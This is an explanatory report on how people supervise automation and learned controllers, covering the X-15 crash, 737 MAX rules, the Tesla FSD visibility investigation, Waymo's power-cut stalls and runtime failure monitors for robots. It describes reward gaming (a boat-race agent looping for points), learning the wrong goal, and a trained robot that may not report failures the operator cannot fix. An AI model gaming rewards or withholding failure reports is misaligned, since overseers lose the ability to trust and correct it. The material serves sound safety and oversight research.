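Most of these displays make automation more transparent. Skraaning and Jamieson have tested this approach in nuclear control rooms. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), they conclude that transparency may be a powerful way to offset the hidden influence of automation on individual components, such as a valve that a controller has been opening unnoticed. They warn designers not to assume the same for agent-oriented automation, which takes on larger tasks and behaves more like another member of the crew.

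Researchers who favour more transparent automation often work with a three-tier model. In the first tier, the automation shows its goals. The second adds its reasons, and the third adds the outcome it expects if people follow its advice. Reviews of such experiments have generally found that people understand the automation better and use it more accurately, often without a higher workload. Many of the experiments ask a participant to accept or reject a recommendation, and knowing the reasons bears directly on that choice. A control-room crew, however, would have to read the explanations while running a whole plant.

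The two sides are also partly testing different things, because definitions of transparency vary. Some require operators to understand in real time what the system is doing, while others require only that the system be understandable and predictable, and designers apply these definitions differently in each field. Skraaning and Jamieson support the goal of transparency. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) argue that automation in nuclear plants has to be understandable and predictable to operators if it is to deliver its promised savings and safety. The evidence supports showing operators what a controller is doing to the equipment, but there is weaker evidence that longer explanations from a more capable system will help a trained crew.

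### Practising failures that nobody announces

Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but the sessions are often predictable. A pilot who knows that an engine will fail on take-off only has to carry out the response, while in real life the crew must first notice the failure and identify it. Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) compared how airline pilots recovered from a stall when they expected it and when it surprised them. Research of this kind suggests that pilots trained in predictable sessions perform well in tests but less well in emergencies.

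Landman's group then tested a different way of training. Twenty airline pilots practised the same kinds of engine and rudder failure in 14 runs, which took about half an hour. The simulator flew like a small twin-propeller aircraft, which most of them knew little about. Ten pilots knew beforehand what would fail and finished all the repeats of one exercise before starting the next. For the other ten, the researchers mixed the exercises, varied the wind and the timing and side of the failure, and at first said only that something would go wrong.

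In the test, the right engine lost power on take-off and the rudder later became much less effective. The pilots had practised both problems, but never together, and nobody had shown them how to land in that condition.

| Result | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Lost control in flight | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Throttle on the good engine at the critical low speed | 19% | 56% |
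| Time to name the engine failure | 22.0 s | 20.5 s |

The difference in landings is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). At low speed, too much power on the working engine turns the aircraft faster than the controls can correct, and three pilots in the predictable group added power just as they were losing control. The other group seems to have learned the principle as well as the drill.

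But varied practice did not make pilots significantly faster at identifying the failures. In a second test, an airspeed indicator drifted from the true speed by one knot each second. The groups took about 118 and 136 seconds to identify the problem, which was again not a significant difference. The training therefore improved how pilots responded to a familiar type of fault in a new situation, but there is no evidence that it made them more alert to faults in general. The researchers tested everyone straight after practice, so the experiment did not measure how long the benefit lasts. Both groups spent about the same time flying during practice, so an airline might not need extra simulator hours to vary its training.

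### What regulators have changed since 2019

The US Congress responded to the 737 MAX accidents with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which required a modern crew-alerting system on new airliner designs certified after the end of 2022. Boeing had not finished certifying the MAX 7 and MAX 10 by then. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* describes how Congress let both go ahead without replacing their "antiquated" alerting systems. In return, Boeing must pay to equip every MAX with a third source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Silencing a false stall warning stops the distracting shaking of the control column, but a pilot who misjudges the situation could also silence a real warning.

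The FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after a review that included human factors and crew alerting. It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, and Ryan (2026) explains in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that this approval set the deadlines for the rest of the fleet. From October 2027 each newly built MAX must have the changes before the FAA will certify it to fly, and airlines must fit them to aircraft already in service by October 2029.

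The rules on assumed pilot responses have changed more slowly. In 2023 a working group of the General Aviation Manufacturers Association reviewed the recommendations that followed the accidents and grouped its own proposals under twelve topics, including assumptions about the crew, pilots' response times and the choice of test pilots who represent the people who will fly the aircraft (GAMA, 2023). The FAA's revised guidance on system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a section on how manufacturers should justify their assumptions. Boeing had tested its assumptions about MCAS in a simulator, so the effect of such guidance will depend on whether regulators require realistic tests that include all the alerts a fault would set off.

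According to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026), the FAA says that the MAX 10's improvements address recommendations from the NTSB as well as the Act. They can only partly address the NTSB's recommendations, because several of those made in 2019, including the one calling for diagnostic systems, concern all airliners, while a correction for one kind of bad data covers only one family of aircraft.

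Regulators also still rely on pilots to handle some known faults. In October 2026 the FAA decided that a software fault in the 737 MAX 10, which affects automatic navigation during certain abandoned landings, was not a safety concern. *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue* (Ryan, 2026) reports the agency's view that pilots remain in control when the fault occurs. That view may well be right, but it depends on the crew noticing a wrong flight path at one of the busiest moments of a flight.

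## How learned controllers fail and what their supervisors see

The controllers in the accidents so far followed rules that engineers had written, so investigators could compare a machine's actions with its rules. A learned controller learns its behaviour from data or by trial and error. Engineers choose the data and decide what counts as success, but nobody writes the rule that turns a sensor reading into an action. When such a controller does something odd, neither its supervisor nor its designer has a written rule to check the action against.

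In the 1960s, the X-15, an American rocket plane, flew with a forerunner of learned controllers. The controller adjusted its own settings throughout a flight, and nobody chose their exact values in advance. It did not learn in the modern sense, because engineers had written the method it used to adjust them.

### A flight controller that tuned itself

An X-15 dropped from under the wing of a bomber, climbed above most of the atmosphere and glided back. At the top of the climb, the air was too thin for the tail surfaces to work, so small rockets turned the aircraft instead. Lower down, moving the tail surfaces had a powerful effect. The controller therefore needed a high gain (the strength of its reaction to an error) in thin air and a low one in thick air.

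The MH-96, which only the third X-15 carried, adjusted its gain in flight. It raised the gain until the control surfaces began to oscillate slightly, a sign that the loop was close to instability, and then lowered it. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describe the quantity behind each adjustment as

y = |filtered control output| − k

The filter passes only the frequencies at which engineers expected instability, and k is the amount of oscillation they would accept. A positive y lowers the gain, and a negative y raises it.

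Pilots liked the result, especially during re-entry. But the MH-96 masked cues they were used to feeling. Lowering the landing gear normally changes an aircraft's trim, which confirms that the lever has worked, but the controller cancelled that change. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) reports ten electronic failures in 65 flights, of which pilots noticed one. Eight had no effect on performance, partly because the system had two channels and could raise the gain of one when the other failed.

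### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams lost control near the top of the climb on his seventh X-15 flight. The times below come from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr.

| Time | What happened to the aircraft | What people saw or said |
|---|---|---|
| 10:31:07 | The motor of an experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for almost three minutes | Data reaching the ground become erratic |
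| 10:31:28 | The disturbance continues | Adams reports computer and instrument warning lights |
| 10:31:40 | A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre goes too far, and the nose starts to drift right | A member of the ground team reports a control problem to the flight controller |
| 10:32:28 | The pitch and roll dampers have disengaged | Adams reports it |
| 10:33:25 | The nose is well off the flight path | The flight controller tells Adams he is in "real good shape" |
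| 10:34:01 | The aircraft is spinning at about five times the speed of sound | Adams reports a spin |
| 10:34:37 | Out of the spin and diving, the control surfaces swing rapidly from limit to limit | |
| 10:34:54 | The aircraft breaks up, and Adams is killed | |

The control room had no display of heading. According to NASA's biography *Michael J. Adams*, the staff saw only large, slow pitching and rolling motions, and some did not believe Adams when he reported the spin.

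Adams had a heading display, but his main attitude instrument had a normal mode and a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. He had switched to the precision mode early in the flight. When he later took manual control of the small rockets, his inputs matched the normal mode, so he was probably misreading the instrument. After the warning lights came on, he also had no backup source of reliable data at that altitude.

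The accident board concluded that the cockpit instruments had worked accurately and that Adams had been distracted, had misread his display and possibly had vertigo. Barshi and colleagues think he was very likely unable to recognise the control problems. They put more of the blame on the aircraft's design and the ground team, neither of which alerted him, and believe he would very likely have survived if the ground had called off the mission. Both accounts include the misread display, but they differ on whether a pilot under that workload could reasonably have read it correctly. The later account is more convincing because it explains why a good pilot made the mistake. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) likewise traces his decisions to a combination of electrical, control and instrument failures.

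### Why the gain went wrong

The rule for adjusting the gain could set it too high or too low. Electrical noise at the monitored frequencies made y positive, so the gain fell even though the aircraft was stable. NASA's 1971 report describes an occasion when this weakened the controls so much that the pilot worked the rockets by hand.

The opposite error, too high a gain, was more dangerous. The tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll and could move no faster than 26 degrees a second. On two earlier flights, large commands saturated the electronics and hid the small oscillations that should have lowered the gain. The gain rose instead, the surfaces could not keep up, and the pilots briefly lost control in roll. The electronics saturated again as Adams came out of the spin in a steep dive. Barshi and colleagues believe that switching off the MH-96 would probably have prevented the final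 oscillation, and that Adams forgot to do so when he took manual control.

Dydek and colleagues tested another part of the explanation by simulating the aircraft and its controller. They assumed that the electrical disturbance removed 80% of the effect of the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, fell into a spin and developed the same kind of oscillation. A modern adaptive controller completed the simulated flight with the same failure. It adapts only to error that isn't caused by saturated controls, so a surface at its limit does not make it respond more strongly.

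They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with modern controllers, a much broader claim than one simulated failure can support. The 80% figure is an assumption, and the simulation reproduced neither the excessive wing rocking nor Adams's recovery from the spin. The simulation does show that a controller designed to adapt could still fail after a sudden change in the aircraft. Their 2010 article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, again examines how the controller and aircraft might have interacted and proposes a replacement controller.

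*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. Few crewed vehicles had flown with such a controller, so this is weak evidence of how safe they are.

### How a controller learns

A modern learned controller is usually a neural network, a program whose output depends on thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, mostly in one of two ways.

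In imitation learning, the network copies people. For the heated tank, engineers could collect years of readings x and the valve openings u that good operators chose, and adjust the weights to make

Σ (network's opening for x − u)²

as small as possible. In reinforcement learning, the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score called the reward. Actions that lead to high rewards become more likely. Engineers can combine the two, for example by starting from human driving and improving it by trial and error.

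An engineer could predict what the valve would do from the two constants in the tank's original controller, but not from reading the network's million weights. Engineers can test the network in as many situations as they like, but the results don't give them a rule that covers untested situations. Even the designer may be unable to answer Wiener's second question, "Why is it doing that?"

A network trained to imitate human drivers may not learn to recover from mistakes that take the car to parts of the road where they never went. Suppose it makes such a mistake in one step out of 1,000. If it cannot recover, a drive of 1,000 steps will include an average of about 370 in unfamiliar conditions, compared with about one for a network that recovers immediately. Both networks have the same error rate of 0.1% on the roads in their training data, so a supervisor cannot tell from that figure which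 one can recover.

### Confident actions in unfamiliar situations

A situation is out of distribution if it is unlike those the controller was trained on. The controller's network still produces an action, because it turns any set of readings into an output. A passenger can see that a driver is uncertain in thick fog, because the driver tends to slow down and lean forward, but a network may steer as smoothly as it did before the fog.

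Its own estimate of confidence may not help. Suppose a network decides whether the road ahead is clear by calculating a score z and converting it to a probability:

P(clear) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A score of 2 gives 88% confidence, 4 gives 98%, and 10 gives 99.995%. An input far outside the training data can produce a very large score just because its values are extreme. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that, for a common type of network, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction as inputs move far enough from the training data. Their proof concerns extreme inputs and doesn't establish how a camera network behaves in ordinary fog, but it does mean that high confidence can't be treated as evidence that a situation is familiar.

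### Good performance towards the wrong goal

A learned controller can also competently control something other than what its designers intended. Suppose the tank has one thermometer near the outlet and another near the steam coil, and the reward depends on keeping the outlet at 80 °C. A stirrer runs throughout training, so the two readings are always equal. A network that has learned to hold the coil thermometer at 80 °C earns the same reward as one that holds the outlet there, and no test with the stirrer running can distinguish the two. If the stirrer stops, the liquid around the coil heats up, the network closes the valve as smoothly as it always has, and the rest of the tank cools.

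Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained a network to reach a coin that always lay at the far right of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the network often avoided every obstacle but passed the coin and went to the right-hand end. It could still navigate the new levels, but it had learned a goal other than reaching the coin.

The designers may also have rewarded the wrong thing. In 2016 OpenAI described a network trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets as they reappeared, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Anyone watching could see that something was wrong because the boat was circling and on fire, whereas the coin player would have looked normal until it ran past the coin.

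Controllers for cars, plants and aircraft could plausibly learn the wrong goal, but none of the cases below establishes that one did. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) describes a milder mismatch between task and purpose. Language and vision models given a narrow task left out dangers that they reported when asked open-ended questions.

### Silent failures at the wheel

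Many cars now steer and brake by themselves while the driver remains responsible. Van Paassen and colleagues note that such cars increasingly use trained networks to interpret sensor data. A driver watching the road cannot tell whether the network has recognised a lorry ahead until the car should have started braking.

Most experiments on taking over from an automated car give the driver a warning. A 2019 meta-analysis by Bo Zhang and colleagues, covering 129 studies, found that drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average to respond. At 30 metres a second (108 km/h), the car travels about 80 metres in that time.

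Drivers can take much longer to take over after a silent failure. A 2019 review by Anthony McDonald and colleagues is the usual source for takeover times of 40 seconds or more, during which a car at the same speed would travel at least 1.2 kilometres. These times are not directly comparable with those after a warning, which are measured from when the driver learns of the problem. In a silent failure, the time is measured from when the automation fails, which may be well before the driver could see anything wrong.

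The simulator study that sorted silent steering failures by how soon the car would leave the road also found that drivers responded later when the failure was gentler and when they had a mental task to do. A gentle drift gives drivers more time, but they use up part of it before they notice. A model built from the results predicted high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

Drivers who are watching the road can still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, an obstacle appeared in the lane and the car did not respond. Twenty-one drivers hit the obstacle while looking at it, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it.

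These experiments used staged failures, so the results do not depend on whether the controller was learned. The experiments measure what a driver does when a car that has been driving well continues as before.

### Tesla's software in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates under the driver's supervision. It relies entirely on cameras. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began investigating crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust had impaired the cameras' view.

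Tesla has a separate function that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes found through Tesla's responses, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

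In these crashes, FSD did not see the road well enough, and the function that should have revealed this gave no warning or acted too late. The drivers could often see glare or dust, but not whether it was impairing the cameras. A driver whose car has handled low sun many times has little reason to treat it as a sign of trouble. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, similarly suggests that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they needed to step in.

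The letter asks Tesla for almost the same quantities that determine the deadline for a supervisor's response: the time from when an obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it, the time from recognition to an alert, and the time from the alert until FSD disengages. It also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise.

Tesla began developing an update to the warning function in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects the count is too low, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently.

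In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation covers 3,203,754 vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way in October, and neither a recall nor a closure has followed. The late and missing warnings are documented, but the regulator has not yet decided whether they amount to a legal defect.

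It is also uncertain how far training caused the crashes. At the time of the fatal crash in 2023, FSD used neural networks to recognise objects but still relied on a lot of handwritten code to drive. In later versions, the whole chain from camera to steering is trained. Glare can also blind a camera regardless of the software. The crashes are therefore good evidence about silent failure in a partly learned system, but weaker evidence that learning caused it.

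In November 2026 Tesla began releasing a version of FSD that shows a live picture of the road and of what FSD is planning to do. The release notes quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) describe the picture as generated in real time. It could help drivers as a forecast display helps pilots, since a driver who sees a lorry through the windscreen but not on the screen has found the failure early. But drivers would have to look away from the road to compare the two. A generated picture might also show a plausible empty road where the cameras saw only glare, though nobody has reported this in Tesla's cars.

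### Waymo's cars in a power cut

Waymo runs driverless taxis. In an ambiguous situation, a car can send a question to remote staff, who answer it but do not steer. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic.

Waymo confirmed a few days later that requests had piled up. Its cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes first sent staff a request to confirm that crossing was safe, and so many requests arrived at once that some cars waited too long for an answer. Waymo said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less delay.

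This failure was easy to recognise because anyone could see a taxi standing at a junction. The cars had detected an unusual situation and requested help, which FSD's warning function had failed to do. But the requests were not independent. Suppose 600 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer. Five people can just keep up. If a power cut makes each car send a request every five minutes, the fleet needs 60 people. As in an alarm flood, a single cause had produced more messages than people could answer, but here each message came from a different machine.

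Waymo's remedy reduces the number of requests cars send to staff, so it depends on the cars acting correctly without checking with staff. The cars crossed thousands of junctions where the traffic lights were out that day, which is encouraging, but Waymo did not publish how often staff had corrected a car's proposed action.

### Learned control in plants and aircraft

Public evidence from chemical plants is mainly of successes. In early 2022 Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a controller trained by reinforcement learning run a distillation column in a Japanese plant for 35 days. Operators had previously set the valves by hand, because conventional controllers could not manage the column well. The companies reported that the learned controller kept the product within specification and saved energy. ENEOS Materials, which took over the plant from JSR in April 2022, adopted the controller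 permanently in 2023.

A distillation column is a comparatively forgiving place to start using a learned controller because it changes slowly, the plant already measures the important quantities, and operators know how to run it by hand. They could judge the controller by the temperatures, levels and valve positions they had always watched. But those readings show what the controller is doing but not why, and a trial with no reported failure cannot show whether operators would recognise one. Operators will also lose their skill at running the column by hand if they seldom do it.

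In 2023, DARPA, the US military's research agency, had learned controllers fly a modified F-16 fighter, the X-62A, in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could switch the controller off, but DARPA reported that they never had to during the dogfights.

Unlike a remote supervisor, the safety pilots had the ordinary view from a cockpit and could feel every turn. They also knew the rules of the exercise, such as the minimum distance between the aircraft, and could check the flying against them. However, they could not easily judge whether a sudden hard turn was a good tactic or the start of an error. An unexpected roll is obvious in level cruise, but in a dogfight almost any manoeuvre might be normal, and the aircraft may be only seconds from a collision.

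## Automatic monitors for learned controllers

A runtime monitor is a separate program that watches a controller in operation and warns the supervisor or takes over. Tesla's function for detecting poor visibility is one example. Such monitors do part of the job of the safety pilots aboard the X-62A, who could switch off its learned controller.

Much of the recent research concerns robot arms, which can fail repeatedly in a laboratory without hurting anyone. Their controllers mostly learn by imitating people. Some are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each attempt at a task, such as folding a towel, is called a run. During each run, the monitor has to predict whether the run will fail.

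### What a monitor can measure

A monitor can check whether the controller's inputs resemble its training data. In one method, engineers take a network g with fixed random weights, which turns any observation x into arbitrary numbers. They then train a second network f to reproduce those numbers on observations from successful runs. The novelty score is

s = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖

The score is small for familiar observations and usually larger for unfamiliar ones, which f was not trained on. A score like this could expose the tank network that learned to control the wrong thermometer, because a gap between the two readings would be unfamiliar even if the valve moved smoothly.

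Novelty doesn't always lead to failure, since a robot may fold a towel of a new colour well. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) tested several monitors on five tasks. One that checked only for unfamiliar observations caught 99% of failures but also raised an alarm in 76% of successful runs.

Disagreement is a second signal. Engineers can train several networks on the same data and compare their outputs, at the cost of running them all. Many robot controllers also choose their movements partly at random, so a monitor can draw several plans from one controller and compare those. The spread of the plans can mislead, because passing an obstacle on the left or on the right may be equally good. Römer and colleagues therefore measure entropy:

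H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of plans that fall into group i. If half the plans go left and half go right, H is 0.69. If they scatter evenly over eight directions, H is 2.08, even when all eight lie between the original two.

Drawing many plans takes time. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a method drawing 256 plans took 1.45 seconds per time step, while the paper's own novelty score took about 0.04 seconds. Comparing plans from one controller also misses consistent mistakes, since the tank network, for example, would close the valve in every sample.

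A monitor can also use the controller's internal activity, the numbers a network computes between input and output. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network trained on this activity from successful and failed runs. It adds less than a millisecond per step. On simulated tasks it was not trained on, it gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one in about 78% of pairs, compared with 74% for the best alternative. But the method needs recorded failures, and its developers collected 30 for each of 13 tasks on a real robot. Collecting failures this way would be hard with cars or aircraft.

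Internal activity may also help with diagnosis. If a gripper closes short of a bowl, an onlooker cannot tell whether the controller misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) splits the activity into features and names those that reliably accompany a known event. If the feature for "about to close" is active and the one for "near the bowl" is not, the monitor reports an early decision to close. The researchers fixed the list of names in advance, so the monitor cannot name a problem that is not on the list. Software agents' written reasoning is a further signal, but most robot controllers do not produce any.

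The simplest sign of failure is lack of progress. A robot exploring a tunnel might raise an alarm if it has moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds, or if its map has not grown for 10 seconds. This check works even when the controller is consistently wrong, but the alarm comes only after the robot has got stuck. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports that combining checks for inconsistent actions and lack of progress allowed earlier and more reliable intervention than any single monitor.

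### From a score to a warning

Most of these signals give a score s at every time step t, and somebody has to decide how high is too high. Conformal prediction sets the threshold from successful runs alone. The procedure that Xu and colleagues use, called FAIL-Detect, works roughly like this:

1. Record a set of successful runs, score every time step, and divide the runs into two groups.
2. From the first group, calculate the average score μₜ at each time step and a width wₜ, which can be larger at steps where scores normally vary more.
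3. For each run in the second group, find its largest excess over the average, D = max over t of (sₜ − μₜ) / wₜ.
4. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α. Sort the n values of D and let h be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In a new run, score each time step as it happens and warn the first time that sₜ > μₜ + h wₜ.

If the second group has 19 runs and the false alarm rate is 5%, the position is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so h is the largest of the 19 D values. If a new successful run resembles the old ones, its D is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it exceeds all the others one time in 20, or 5% of the time. If h is 3, the threshold is 3.5 at a step where the average score is 2 and the width is 0.5, and 7 at a step where the average is 4 and the width is 1.

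The limit applies to a whole run, so a supervisor can use it to estimate the number of false alarms in a day. With fewer than 19 runs in the second group, no finite threshold guarantees the 5% limit. Xu and colleagues had only 12 to 18 runs for some of their tests on a real robot. With 12 runs, even a threshold set at the largest value guarantees only a limit of one in 13, or about 8%.

The method doesn't guarantee how many failures the monitor will catch, because it uses no data from failures. Even a score that can't detect failures would meet the 5% limit on false alarms. The limit is also no longer guaranteed when new runs stop resembling the old ones, which is when a learned controller is most likely to fail.

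### What the monitors caught

Römer and colleagues tested their own monitor, FIPER, on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair under a table. In many of the runs they changed the conditions, for example by altering the size of the blocks a robot had to sort. FIPER normally warns only if both novelty and entropy are too high. The table shows averages over the five tasks and gives warning times as a share of the longest allowed run.

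| Rule for warning | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Average time of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores high, looser threshold without a guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores high, conformal threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score high, conformal threshold | 98% | 82% | 8% |

The researchers set the conformal threshold for false alarm rates between 1% and 10%, and the changed conditions probably explain much of the excess over that range. With the looser threshold, FIPER caught every failure in the two real tasks and raised false alarms in 30% of the successful rope runs and 7% of the successful chair runs. These rates are rough because each task had only 20 test runs.

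Xu and colleagues had a two-armed robot fold a red towel and wipe up a spill. They scored the monitors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs not flagged, so guessing scores 50%. The best scores on the robot averaged about 74%. The researchers then crumpled the towel and put a spatula beside it, or replaced the usual cleaning towel with a green one. Most monitors did worse with thresholds from the original conditions, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Many of those runs were slow or jerky, so the alarms had some basis. Setting new thresholds from successful runs in the changed conditions helped, but a plant would have to collect such runs after every change.

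A monitor that does well on one task may do badly on another. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, compared several on the same recorded runs of a real robot. Their own monitor judges the current camera image and also predicts what the robot's next movements will lead to. These are some of the balanced accuracies:

| Signal | Folding cloth | Stacking plates | Picking up cubes |
|---|---|---|---|
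| Current image and predicted result (ReAP) | 71% | 90% | 80% |
| Internal activity | 69% | 89% | 68% |
| Novelty, with the score Xu and colleagues favour | 65% | 89% | 63% |
| Novelty and entropy together (FIPER) | 51% | 76% | 80% |

FIPER was no better than guessing on the cloth task and tied for best on the cube task. ReAP's developers ran the comparison, which may favour their monitor, but the other monitors' results also varied widely between tasks.

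*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tried to make the internal-activity monitor more robust by adding runs with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration. The paper reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are true. On a real robot in changed conditions, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54 with one controller and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. Calling every run a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77. That rule gets a high F1 when most runs fail, but 0.54 is still a poor result.

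Monitors can perform much worse in physical tests than in simulation. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) describes a robot that steers a wire through blood vessels. In simulation, its monitors caught at least 99.3% of failures, typically 20 to 27 control steps ahead. In a physical test setup, the predicted risk rose before failures, but it also rose during successful runs and often passed the warning level.

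It is hard to say whether any of these warnings came in time, because most studies report when the alarm sounded as a share of the run. A warning 30% of the way through is useless if the robot dropped the glass at 20%. For *FailureSpot* (2026), researchers checked each run frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task, so the delay can be measured. A supervisor would also need to know how late they could step in and still save the run.

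### Two hundred runs a day

Suppose a supervisor oversees robots that make 200 runs a day, of which 1% fail. The monitor catches 80% of failures and raises an alarm in 5% of good runs. An average day has 2 failures and 198 good runs, so the supervisor gets 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 true alarms and 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 false ones. About one alarm in seven is true. The next table adds FIPER's measured rates for comparison.

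| Failures caught | Good runs with an alarm | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 1.6 | 9.9 | 14% |
| 72% | 16% | 1.4 | 31.7 | 4% |
| 91% | 35% | 1.8 | 69.3 | 3% |

The last two rows are probably too pessimistic for a steady production line, because FIPER's tests included many changed conditions. But robots in laboratory studies fail often, which makes monitors look better than they would in ordinary use. If half of the 200 runs failed, the monitor in the first row would give 80 true alarms and 5 false ones, so 94% of its alarms would be true.

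Even at 14%, the monitor is useful because the supervisor checks 11 or 12 runs a day instead of watching 200. But two failures every five days pass without an alarm, and a supervisor who relies on the monitor may be less likely to notice them. Römer and colleagues point out that the right balance depends on the work. A misplaced parcel in a warehouse is seldom dangerous and each false alarm takes up somebody's time, while a robot assisting a surgeon may justify many false alarms for the sake of an early warning of a real failure.

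### Do the warnings help people?

No published study seems to have measured whether these monitors help supervisors recognise more failures of a learned controller, or recognise them sooner. In the robot tests above, researchers compared alarms with the outcomes of runs. Liu and colleagues, for instance, recorded the alarms without letting them affect the robot.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with human participants in which a robot explored tunnel-like surroundings and a remote operator could help by marking a point for it to drive to. The researchers trained the robot to ask for help when it was unlikely to make progress alone and the operator was likely to improve matters. Participants carried out three missions with different kinds of alert. The learned alerts led to more progress per alert and a lower workload than alerts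 at fixed thresholds.

Those results are good for a team exploring a tunnel, but they don't show that operators became better at recognising trouble. The training also penalised the robot for requesting help when the operator's help brought no progress. A robot trained this way may not report a failure that the operator can't fix, although the operator of a dangerous machine would still need to know about it.

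*SPIRIT* (2026) reports a study in which people operated a robot arm remotely with some automatic guidance. When the system's interpretation of its camera images became uncertain, it switched the guidance off and left the person in full control. Every participant completed the task despite failures of the vision system, and they did better on all measures than with guidance that stayed on. They also found that the displays and the forces in the hand controls helped them understand the robot's level of confidence. But the system removed the bad guidance itself, so participants could complete the task without detecting the failure.

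### When a simpler controller takes over

Some failures leave no time for a person to respond, so in runtime assurance the monitor switches control to a second controller instead of only warning. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual design, called Simplex. It combines a high-performance controller whose safety nobody can guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them. Engineers verify the simple controller and the switching rule, so they don't have to prove anything about the learned controller.

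The monitor has to switch while the backup can still prevent harm. For a warehouse robot whose backup only brakes, the switching distance from an obstacle is

d = v² / (2a) + vΔt

where v is the speed, a the braking deceleration and Δt the time between checks. At 2 metres a second, with a deceleration of 1 m/s² and ten checks a second, d is 2.2 metres. If the floor might be slippery and engineers can count on only half that deceleration, d grows to 4.2 metres. The robot will then brake for shelves that its learned controller would have steered around.

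*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reduces such caution by calculating the safe region from current conditions and choosing among several backup controllers. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a vehicle whose main controller had learned by imitation. They note that the main alternative, a filter that adjusts unsafe commands, can make the controls chatter, or switch rapidly back and forth.

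The guarantee also depends on the measurements. If the robot's cameras miss a shelf, the monitor does not detect the distance shrinking to 2.2 metres. A second copy of the same vision network may miss the shelf too. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) makes this point about learned components in general and favours pairing different algorithms or kinds of sensor.

A takeover can surprise the supervisor, partly because the backup may not offer the same functions as the learned controller, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) notes. If a robot in the warehouse has been working well and stops in an open aisle, the supervisor could be seeing a takeover, a failure of the learned controller or a flat battery. Takeovers are also automatic mode changes, which experienced pilots often miss even when the display labels them.

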